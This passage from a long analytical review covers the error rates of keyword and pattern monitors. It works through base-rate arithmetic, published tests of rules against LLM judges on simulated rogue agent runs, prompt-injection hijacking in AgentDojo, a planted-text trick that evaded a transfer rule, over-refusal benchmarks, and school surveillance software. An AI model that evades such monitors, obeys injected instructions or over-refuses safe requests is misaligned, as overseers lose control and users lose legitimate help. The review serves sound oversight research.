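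Correlated misses can weaken detection. A rule with 90% recall would catch at least one of two dangerous steps in a task 99% of the time if its misses were independent. But an agent that uses a deletion command missing from the rule's list will probably use it both times, so the rule would miss both steps.

Axelsson also asked what counts as one case. The 10,000 daily actions might form 200 tasks of 50 steps, with the 10 dangerous actions in 10 different tasks. Counting tasks instead of actions raises the base rate from 0.1% to 5%, but it doesn't make the alarms much more informative. If alarms are independent, the tripwire would interrupt about 121 harmless tasks and nearly all 10 dangerous ones, so only about 7% of the interrupted tasks would contain a dangerous action.

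### When an alarm is worth raising

A precision of 4% may still be acceptable, depending on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the action behind an alarm is dangerous, *M* the cost of letting a dangerous action run, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *V* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. With one, the company pays *V*, plus *p* × (1 − *c*) × *M* for the dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. The review is therefore worthwhile when

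*p* × *c* × *M* > *V*

Suppose a review takes one minute and the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions. With *p* at 4.3%, an alarm is worth raising if a miss would be worse than losing about 29 minutes of work. Losing a client's photographs would be far worse than that, but losing a folder that the computer can regenerate in a minute would not.

Medicine has long used this kind of reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment. A doctor should start testing at the lower probability and treat without testing at the higher one.

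*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) considers a case where missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. In the test data, 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusion attempts. The cheapest setting for the detector had a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 0.015%. By the precision formula, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false, but responding to every alarm would still cost less than ignoring them all. Ignoring every alarm would be cheapest if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an intrusion. If more than about 0.7% of sessions were intrusions, the cheapest policy would be to treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

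In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the threshold for language-model agents with a perfect reviewer (*c* = 1). If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25%. They also prove that expected costs rise if the agent systematically over- or underestimates this chance.

A word rule doesn't produce a probability, so someone has to estimate *p* from past alarms, preferably for each rule separately. If one rule raises 100 of the 209 daily alarms but none of the nine real ones, the average across all rules makes it look more useful than it is.

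The simple threshold also assumes that refusing a harmless action wastes no time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) accounts for mistakes in both directions. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly refuses 20% of harmless actions, and each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes. These refusals then waste an average of almost two minutes per alarm, which is longer than the review itself takes. A miss would have to waste about 85 minutes, rather than 29, to justify the alarm.

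Even when every alarm is worth reviewing, people may not have time to review them all. At a minute each, 209 alarms a day take about three and a half hours. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed review budget, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected savings, so each additional review is expected to save no more than the one before. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends setting a detector's threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Word rules have no threshold to adjust, but their owner can narrow them or drop the ones that save the least per review.

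The catch rate *c* may fall as alarms increase. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. If that set number is 25, a person who reviewed all 209 alarms in one run would catch only about three of the nine dangerous actions. If precision were 50%, there would be only 18 alarms, and the same person would catch all nine. Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it in people, so the numbers are only an illustration. But if reliability does decline with load, every false alarm takes time to review and also makes the reviewer more likely to miss a real one.

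### Why misses are hard to count

Anyone who reviews alarms can count the false ones. Misses are harder to count because they are among the actions the rule didn't flag. In the example, there are about 9,791 of these a day, and only one is dangerous. Nobody looks at them unless something visibly goes wrong, and a leaked password may cause no visible trouble for months.

The obvious check is to have people examine a random sample. Suppose they look at 3,000 silent actions, drawn from many days, and find nothing dangerous. If the true rate of danger among silent actions were *q*, the chance of such a result would be (1 − *q*)^3,000. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.1%, so the sample rules out only higher rates at the usual 95% level of confidence. (For any large sample with no finds, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.)

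But 0.1% of the silent actions is about ten a day, as many as all the dangerous actions in the example. A rule that missed all ten would still pass this check about one time in twenty, and one that missed five would pass more than one time in five. To show that no more than about one dangerous action a day gets through, reviewers would have to examine some 30,000 silent actions and find none dangerous. At half a minute each, that would take 250 hours.

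Recall estimates have the same problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the standard method for document searches. People check samples of both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, then divide the number in the retrieved group by the total. The paper notes that this estimate is biased because it is a ratio of uncertain quantities. In the example, the true recall is 90%, but no possible result gives an estimate close to that. Finding no missed actions among the 3,000 gives an estimate of 100%, finding one gives about 73%, and finding two gives about 58%.

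### Stratified samples and planted test cases

Stratified sampling puts more of the labeling effort where misses are likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using a classifier to sort the comments that remain visible into bins. People then label a random sample from each bin and weight the results by the bin's size.

In the example, a classifier might put 791 of the silent actions in a suspicious bin and 9,000 in an ordinary one. Reviewers could check 600 from each. If the missed action is in the suspicious bin, they have about a 76% chance of finding it, compared with 12% if they drew 1,200 at random from all silent actions. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people make the final judgements and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

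A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. If the missed action is in the ordinary bin, the reviewers will probably not find it, and if they do, it counts as 15 misses. Even if they find none in their sample from that bin, the bin could still contain more than 40 missed actions. Stratification therefore helps most when the classifier detects dangers that the word rule misses, so a classifier that relies on the same words would be a bad choice.

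The other remedy is to plant dangerous cases and count how many set off the rule. In the largest test Axelsson reviewed, the experimenters inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. *StepShield* generated its misbehaving runs from 127 incident patterns, partly because real events were too rare for statistics. A company could send 100 dangerous commands through a copy of its gate that executes nothing. If the rule fires on 90, its recall on commands of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%, a much narrower range than the company could get by checking 3,000 random actions that didn't set off the rule.

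Planted cases can also help estimate the number of real misses. If the rules flag 90% of planted cases and reviewers confirm nine real dangerous actions a day, the total is about ten a day (9 / 0.9), so the rules miss about one. This assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous action they see and that the planted cases resemble real ones.

The assumption that test commands resemble real dangerous actions is weak, because people who write test commands tend to think of the same words as people who write rules. In the network test, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. If the rules caught 60% of real dangerous actions rather than 90%, the same nine confirmed alarms would imply 15 dangerous actions a day, six of them missed.

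## Error rates measured on AI agents

Most published tests of keyword and pattern rules on AI agents use planted cases, partly because companies seldom release their logs. The results vary widely. A broad list of patterns fired on more than three-quarters of harmless runs, while a narrow one never fired on a harmless command but missed nearly nine in ten dangerous ones.

### A broad list of 847 patterns

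*StepShield* tested 847 regular expressions derived from public collections of attack techniques and code-scanning rules. The main test used 216 coding-agent runs. In 108, the agent turned rogue at a known step, for example by sending secrets to an outside address, and in the other 108 it completed the same tasks faithfully. The researchers developed the expressions without using the incident templates behind these runs.

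Each detector read a run one step at a time, and only its first alarm counted.

| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| 23 kinds of behavioural constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| Patterns first, then the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |

The patterns fired on 93 rogue runs and 84 clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The constraints, such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted folder, also fired about equally often on both kinds of run.

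In the combined system, the judge checked only the steps that the patterns could not classify confidently, about a quarter of the total. The combined system did worse than the judge alone on every measure in the table, because the judge never checked the other steps, whether the patterns had flagged or cleared them.

*StepShield* also projected precision for a setting where 8.1% of runs are rogue. The precision formula implies that about 9% of the patterns' alarms would be real, compared with 60% of the judge's. Flagging every run would give a precision of 8.1%, so an alarm from the patterns adds almost no information about whether a run is rogue.

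Because false alarms accumulate over the steps of a run, the rate per step is much lower than 77.8%. Runs in the larger test set average 12.7 steps. If the patterns fire independently and with the same probability *f* at each step, then

1 − (1 − *f*)^12.7 = 0.778

which gives an *f* of about 11%, or one false alarm every nine steps.

The independence assumption is doubtful. The researchers placed the rogue step at random between the second step and the next-to-last, so it fell around step 7 in an average run. The patterns' first alarm came an average of five steps before the rogue step, or around step 2. With a constant 11% chance, it would have come closer to step 5. Some patterns probably match things agents routinely do at the start of a task.

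### Why the patterns' timing was no better than random

The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the rogue step or within the next three steps. An earlier alarm does not count, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. A detector that flagged every run at a random step would score 0.24, about the same as the patterns' 0.23. Multiplying each rate by recall shows that the patterns flagged about 20% of all rogue runs in time, while the judge flagged 85%.

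The patterns match wording that occurs throughout a run. For example, a pattern for opening a password file might fire when an agent loads its settings at step 2, before it steals the passwords at step 9. The run counts as detected even though the flagged step was harmless. Much of the patterns' 86.1% recall comes from such false alarms in rogue runs.

*StepShield* counted only the first alarm, which makes more sense for a monitor that shuts the agent down than for a lexical tripwire. After a false alarm at step 2, a person can let the agent continue, and the same pattern can fire again at step 9. The results leave out these later alarms, so they don't show how often the patterns fire on the rogue step itself. A tripwire might catch more than the timing figure suggests, but by then the person would already have approved one or more harmless actions.

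### How much the result depends on the test runs

GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote all the runs. The researchers told them what task to perform and, for rogue runs, what violation to commit and at which step. They acknowledge that the resulting logs look tidier than real ones. The clean runs also use the same tasks as the rogue ones, so they probably contain more security-related commands than everyday programming does, which would raise the false positive rate.

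The same patterns did much better on a larger set of 1,278 runs, firing on 18.6% of clean runs, or about 1.6% of steps under the same assumption. The judge did much worse, flagging 36.4% of clean runs. *StepShield* explains that these clean runs came from the templates used to develop the patterns, which made them artificially easy for the patterns and hard for the judge. The explanation is convincing for the patterns, but the paper gives no reason why familiar templates would be harder for the judge.

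*StepShield* concludes that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, but its evidence supports the narrower claim that this list worked tolerably on the kinds of tasks its developers had in mind and failed on new ones.

### A narrow list of 50 patterns

Yang compared AgentTrust with a blocklist of 50 handwritten patterns for well-known dangers, such as deleting the whole disk or running a script straight from the internet. The test had 300 single actions, of which Yang had labelled 133 safe to allow, 38 deserving a warning and 129 dangerous enough to block.

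| Method | Correct verdicts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-pattern blocklist | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| AgentTrust's 170 rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% |

The blocklist stopped 15 of the 129 dangerous actions and none of the 133 harmless ones. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than the 44.3% that a gate would get by allowing everything. On the 630 commands Yang also used to test the normaliser, the blocklist again raised no false alarms but missed 85.2% of the dangerous commands.

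The two sets together contain 321 harmless actions. Zero false alarms on that many actions is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.9%, ten times the 0.09% that the company in the earlier example would need for half its alarms to be real.

The last two rows of the table both use DeepSeek-V3. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling chatbots, flagged nearly every harmless action, while a short prompt asking the model for a verdict flagged 7.5%. A poorly set up LLM judge can therefore produce as many false alarms as a bad word list. DeepSeek-V3 and *StepShield*'s GPT-4.1-mini are old models, and current ones would probably make better judges.

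AgentTrust's own rules scored 95.0% on a benchmark that Yang built, labelled alone, and used to develop the rules, so the score is not a fair estimate of their performance elsewhere. An early version with 22 rules gave correct verdicts on 44.3% of the same actions, and the next version, with 68, reached 94.0%.

For a later version of AgentTrust, Yang tested the rules on new actions, which a second person also labelled. The rules gave the correct verdict on 48.1% of them, while four LLM judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud services and related tools. The rules' overall score rose to 56%, but stayed at 29% for databases, 59% for system monitoring and 50% for software supply chains.

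Yang argues that more rules cannot help in these categories because harmless and harmful actions have the same wording. This is true when the two commands are identical, but in one of Yang's examples, sending routine usage data and sending stolen data, the address often differs. A rule can check the address, although a thief might also use an approved one. The failure of one additional set of rules doesn't show that every other set would fail. The test consisted mainly of attacks that depend on intent, so the 48.1% is weak evidence of performance on ordinary work.

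### Comparing the broad and narrow lists

| | 847 patterns | 50 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one case | a run of about 13 steps | a single action |
| Dangerous cases flagged | 86.1% | 11.6% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Correct verdicts | 54% | 49.3% |

The lists have similar accuracy despite making opposite mistakes. Adding a pattern can only add alarms, so a broader list will generally catch more and raise more false alarms. But the two columns come from different benchmarks, so they don't show the size of either increase.

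A list has about 13 chances to fire during a run, but only one on a single action. If the narrow list had a false positive rate of 0.9% per action, which is consistent with the data, it would fire on about 11% of harmless 12.7-step runs. Yang's harmless cases also include routine development commands, while *StepShield*'s come from tasks designed around an attack. Finally, different people decided what counted as dangerous in each project.

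Tests that compare detectors on the same cases avoid these problems. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that a pattern-based detector had an average recall of 20% and no false alarms, while an LLM judge had a recall of 26% and a false positive rate of 13.3%. If 1% of cases were fraudulent, the judge would raise about 220 false alarms for each additional fraud it caught. *Agentic Commerce Bench* concludes that neither detector is preferable until someone specifies the costs.

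The judge's result was weak partly because it had access only to the agent's reasoning. In one type of fraud, that reasoning contradicts the payment the agent makes. The judge caught 5% of these cases, while the pattern-based detector caught 19%.

*Parallax* (2026) reports tests of a security layer for agents on 50 legitimate actions. Fixed rules and heuristics raised no false alarms. When a trained classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because it was trained on hostile instructions rather than agents' actions. The result for the rules is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, since a rule with a 5% rate would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in 50 actions.

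### Rules about the kind of action

The two long lists mostly match the wording of commands, but a rule can instead check labelled fields that describe what an action does. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent submits a plan before it acts. The plan lists each step's tool, arguments, required permissions, side effects and cost, and whether the step is irreversible or involves sensitive data. Nine rules check these fields. One flags irreversible actions, and another flags operations that use wildcards to cover many files.

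The rules still depend partly on words. To test them on other researchers' benchmarks, Hossain and colleagues used keyword tables to work out what each tool does.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on recorded runs. Its five rules require an earlier approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. The recordings contain almost no approvals, so in practice each rule fires whenever a tool's name contains a verb such as "delete" or "transfer". The authors acknowledge that a keyword list would give the same verdicts.

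| Rules | Test | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rules on plans | the researchers' own plans | 94.2% | 4.0% |
| Nine rules on plans | R-Judge | 84.1% | about 15% |
| Nine rules on plans | AgentHarm | 70.5% | about 68% |
| Five rules on tool names | R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| Five rules on tool names | AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Five rules on tool names | AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
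| Five rules on tool names | AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the precision and recall that Hossain and colleagues report.)

The first row is the weakest evidence for the nine rules. The researchers generated the plans from their own templates, and only 25 were safe, so the one false alarm is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

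R-Judge, a public collection of agent records with safety labels, is a better test because the researchers didn't write it. The nine rules did well on it, but two details make the result less certain. Eighty R-Judge records contain only conversation, so the researchers gave them placeholder steps, and their full system scored lower when they left these records out. They also added a rule for permanent actions, which improved the results on smart-home devices.

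The five rules flagged a similar share of harmless R-Judge records but far fewer dangerous ones. Kekatos and colleagues chose their keywords before measuring the results and later corrected only matching errors. They attribute the low recall to cases such as leaked private information and unsafe advice, where the danger is in the text and no particular type of action reveals it.

AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that often use the same tools. Because Hossain and colleagues also left the user's request out of the plans, the fields contained no useful information, and the rules flagged both kinds of task almost equally often. The researchers also tested their full system, which adds checks on arguments and a trained risk score, on 200 plans written without reference to the rules' vocabulary. It stopped 16 of the 35 plans that should have run. GPT-4o was more accurate on this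 test but far slower.

Rules on structured actions can also take earlier steps into account. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 dangerous sessions in which the critical step looked harmless when checked alone. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and then sends the contents to an outside address. Without memory, their system missed the critical step in all 95. When it kept a record of the sensitive items, permissions, costs and refused attempts so far, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. Because the researchers wrote the sessions themselves, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in real work, but the comparison shows why checking each command separately is not enough.

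### When the dangerous action is also the job

AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material can hijack an agent. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 6,680 GPT-4o runs that had been attacked, 1,931 of them successfully, and 123 harmless runs. The banking results show the main difficulty, which is that attackers and customers both want the agent to transfer money, so a rule on transfers fires on both.

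At the overall rates, if 1% of runs contained a successful attack, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider rules with this many false alarms suitable for choosing cases for human review but not for automatically blocking actions.

A later version of the money-transfer rule fired only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this condition cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also cut the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. The figures for harmless runs come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but the effect held across other models. In 700 harmless runs, the condition removed 75 false alarms and could not add any, because it only narrowed the rule.

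The condition also created a weakness. When the researchers planted the attacker's details in the runs, formatted to look like account data, 94% of the flagged runs no longer set off an alarm. They fixed this by accepting only details returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted text then had no effect, and the other error rates stayed the same.

Two errors in the rules affected the first results. The rules treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so they also matched "Slack", the name of a chat program in the benchmark. They also misclassified some harmless lookups as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

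Kekatos and colleagues also measured timing, and found that their rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. They count the early alarms as chances to prevent harm, whereas *StepShield* gives no credit for an alarm before the agent goes rogue. An early alarm helps only if the flagged action gives the reviewer some reason to suspect the later harm.

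### A number pattern and a tool-error trigger

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested triggers for wrong answers rather than dangerous actions. The monitor withheld the agent's answer after a second failed or badly formed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in none of the tools' results. A system could use the same triggers to pass the case to a person.

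GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked through 600 tasks both with and without the monitor. A stop counted as correct if the model had answered that task wrongly without the monitor, which happened on 56% of tasks. The tool-error trigger fired 139 times with a precision of 0.85. The number trigger fired 62 times with a precision of 0.24, worse than the 0.56 expected from stopping tasks at random. One reason is that its pattern also matched list numbering and the separate parts of dates, such as the "05" in 2026-05-14.

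These figures depend on an unreliable way of marking answers. Gurram first used a text match, which accepted any answer that shared certain words with a reference text. On 100 runs that people had also marked, its results matched theirs no more often than chance would predict. Many reference texts only described the task, so an answer about the weather in Mumbai could pass by mentioning Mumbai, even if it gave the wrong temperature.

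Gurram then marked the answers again with a program that worked out which calls the agent should have made and what the tools should have returned. Of the 186 stops that the program could check, 100 were on wrong answers, a precision of 0.54. Stopping at random would have given a precision of about 0.70, because the stricter marking found many more wrong answers overall. Some of the shortfall may come from variation between the two runs. The 0.54 figure covers both triggers together, so it can't be used to check the tool-error trigger's own figure of 0.85.

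The tool-error trigger also depends heavily on the surrounding software. The original prompt didn't list the arguments each tool accepted, so many calls failed. When Gurram added them, most badly formed calls disappeared and the trigger fired on only 2.7% of runs. The trigger didn't help catch plausible mistakes. When Gurram replaced a correct argument with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London, it fired on 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% without the change.

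## Word lists in content moderation and message monitoring

Online platforms and schools applied word lists to people's messages long before developers applied them to agents. Messages are harder to judge by their wording than tool calls, because a command in a tool call runs if the gate allows it, while a threatening sentence may be a threat, a report of one, or part of a short story.

### Why harmless text matches a list

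Harmless text can match a word list for at least five reasons:

- A listed word can have another meaning. "I had this queer feeling we were being watched" matches a list that treats "queer" as a slur.
- The writer may quote a phrase to condemn it, as in "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful."
- A group may have reclaimed a slur. Many gay people now call themselves queer, for instance.
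- A word can be offensive in one dialect and ordinary in another. "Fag" is a slur in American English but an everyday word for a cigarette in Britain.
- A name can contain a listed string. A rule for "sex" that ignores word boundaries fires on "Essex", an English county.

Matching whole words fixes the last problem but not the other four, because in those the listed word is in the text and only the context makes it harmless.

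### How often a listed word means hate speech

A hate-speech lexicon is a list of words and phrases that people associate with hate speech. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of detection methods, calls Hatebase the most popular one, with terms in 95 languages.

Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets that contained Hatebase terms and paid people to label a random sample. At least three people read each tweet, and they were told not to treat any word by itself as proof of hate speech. A majority of readers judged only 5% of the 24,802 tweets to be hate speech, 76% to be offensive but not hateful, and about 17% to be neither. Readers unanimously labeled only 1.3% as hate speech.

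The lexicon's precision was therefore about 5% for hate speech. A platform that banned all offensive language would count about 81% of the same matches as correct. The study gives no figure for recall, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term.

A recent search casts doubt on the 2021 overview's suggestion that a lexicon can have high precision if it isn't too broad. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) searched 375 million public tweets, all from one day in September 2022, for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people and that they considered unambiguous. The search found 90 tweets, but only five were actual violent hate speech, a precision of 5.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 12%).

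The other 85 tweets presumably quoted, reported or mocked the phrases. The researchers collected tweets about ten minutes after posting, and Twitter may have removed some genuine calls for violence by then, which would make the phrases look less precise than they were. The nine phrases also matched only a tiny fraction of the violent hateful tweets posted that day, which Tonneau and colleagues estimate at about 11,000 in the eight languages they studied.

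Yang's narrow blocklist for agents, by contrast, raised no false alarms on 321 harmless actions. One likely reason is that people often repeat a slogan to oppose it, whereas an agent has little reason to put a disk-wiping command in a tool call except to run it. An agent can still mention a command without running it, as in the commit message "Stop using rm in build script".

### Classifiers that react to single words

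A classifier can in principle use context, but early ones often reacted to the same words as a list. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a test designed to expose this, which includes the first two example sentences above. The test has 3,728 short texts in 29 categories, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Many of the harmless texts differ from a hateful one by only a few words. The researchers based the categories partly on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several of them worried that moderation systems penalise people who quote abuse to challenge it.

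The table shows how often each of three systems left harmless text unflagged. Perspective is a comment-scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and SiftNinja is a commercial filter. Llama-3 is an open model from Meta. Its figures come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over several definitions of hate speech.

| Harmless text | Perspective, 2020 | SiftNinja, 2020 | Llama-3, 2025 |
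|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% | 6.3% |
| Negates a hateful statement ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% | 63.1% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 28.4% | 18.5% | 29.3% |
| Uses a slur in another sense | 63.3% | 33.3% | 74.1% |

SiftNinja did well on the first two rows mainly because it rarely flagged anything without a slur. It caught half of the sentences that expressed hate with a slur, but less than a quarter in every other hateful category. It also flagged more than 80% of the reclaimed slurs, so it behaved much like a list of slurs.

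Names of groups can have the same effect. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test of 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service marked 385 of the 400 as toxic. The services' false positive rates ranged from 3% to 58% on long news-style comments and from 41% to 77% on short posts with explicit language.

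Current language models do far better on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran it on four models in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless texts not flagged, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. On quoted hate, one of the models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, got 146 of 173 sentences right, whereas Perspective got only 27 right in 2020. The new scores may be somewhat inflated, because HateCheck has been public for years and the models may have seen its sentences in training.

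The good results also may not carry over to other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Models had the most trouble with slang on these tests, and they also struggled with replies that challenge hate.

Models can also be inconsistent in ways that a word rule is not. Hy4 Preview, another of Wang and Song's four models, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you", but treated the version about women as personal dislike. A pattern that matched the words around the group's name would flag both.

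Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's gap for women barely changed, but the model began to miss more hate against immigrants because it in effect used the definition as a list, and immigration status wasn't on it.

### From test sentences to real messages

High scores on test sentences don't guarantee high precision on a platform. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. A model that caught 96% of these and flagged 4% of the rest would have a precision of about 6.5%, barely better than the 2017 lexicon's. When they tested GPT-5.1 on their sample of real tweets, it achieved high recall only with very low precision.

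Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as hate speech. Of the tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, 38% were merely offensive, the category that produced most of the lexicon's matches. Similarly, Wang and Song found that all four models misclassified the same 26 texts, 24 of which were insults or threats against individuals or groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage."

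A classifier that scores each message is still useful for choosing what people should read. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At the average base rate, about one in 22 of those high-scoring tweets would be hateful. Unlike a plain word list, the scores give reviewers an order, so they can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

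### Safe requests with alarming words

Chatbots make the same mistake when they refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. XSTest, first released in 2023, measures this with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and describes the safe ones as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe".

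Recent models refuse few of the safe prompts in older tests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to refuse more tactfully, and that version declined between 3.6% and 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models in August 2026 and found that models now refuse so few prompts in the classic collections that these tests hardly distinguish between them.

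Jordan kept one count of the models' own refusals and another of blocks by the providers' separate safety classifiers. A company that improves its model may still have a classifier that blocks too much.

Specialised subjects also remain a problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same biology research prompts to a range of models and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. That spread probably reflects different company policies on biological risk as well as reactions to particular words, so it doesn't directly measure false matches.

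### School monitoring software

A chatbot user who is wrongly refused can usually rephrase the question. A false alarm can have more serious consequences when it goes to someone with authority over the writer. School monitoring software is a well-documented example.

Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, scans pupils' school accounts. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025), it looked for keywords such as "suicide", "self-harm", "bomb" and "gun", and scanned pictures and videos. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, says that AI and its outside "safety experts" review the material before administrators receive an alert.

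Not every supplier has this middle step. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten advertised automatic flagging with AI, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers. Twelve said they monitor pupils 24 hours a day.

Suppliers rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from public records. Gaggle sent the Lawrence school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, about four a day. Officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including more than 200 about homework, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). Their precision was therefore a little over a third.

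This figure doesn't measure the precision of the keywords. Gaggle says its staff remove false positives first, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so a larger share of the original matches was probably harmless. The alerts also include images. In one case, administrators questioned students from a photography class about suspected nudity, but the students said their pictures contained none.

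A system that reacts to a subject rather than a writer's intentions can be expected to flag homework. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle raised suicide alerts about over 1,000 documents and violence alerts about almost 800, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (Seattle Times and Associated Press, 2025). Many of the alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay about consent, a silly chat between friends and a short story whose author had to go to the principal's office. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that GoGuardian, a rival product, flagged Bible verses because they contained the word "naked".

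### What happened to the pupils

Alerts can expose private information even when nobody punishes the pupil. In Vancouver, at least six students may have been outed to school officials after writing about gender dysphoria or being gay or transgender, according to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. Anyone with the link could also open the screenshots attached to alerts. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but says emergency contacts need immediate access before then because they often receive alerts on their phones late at night.

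Some alerts reach the police. Futurism reports that laws in Florida and Tennessee require schools to tell the police when a student hints at violence. In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years, and the authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalised at least 72 of them. The figure doesn't show how many of these decisions were mistakes, since some of the students may have been in real danger.

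Students in Lawrence sued their school district in federal court. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that they accuse the district of searching everyone's work without any reason to suspect wrongdoing. By October 2025 the district had replaced Gaggle with another monitoring product.

Defenders of the software point to children it has helped. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) described a man in Michigan who tried to email pornographic videos to an 11-year-old girl in New York. Gaggle intercepted the emails before they reached her and alerted the district, which called the police. This is a strong case for scanning messages from strangers, but it provides little evidence on whether keywords in pupils' own writing identify pupils at risk.

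Gaggle also claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the company designed the measure itself. A count of alerts followed by help cannot show how many of those pupils would otherwise have died. A convincing estimate would need a comparison with similar pupils whose schools didn't use the software.

The Seattle Times and the Associated Press cite a 2023 report by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, pointed out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

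### Requests for a person and signs of distress

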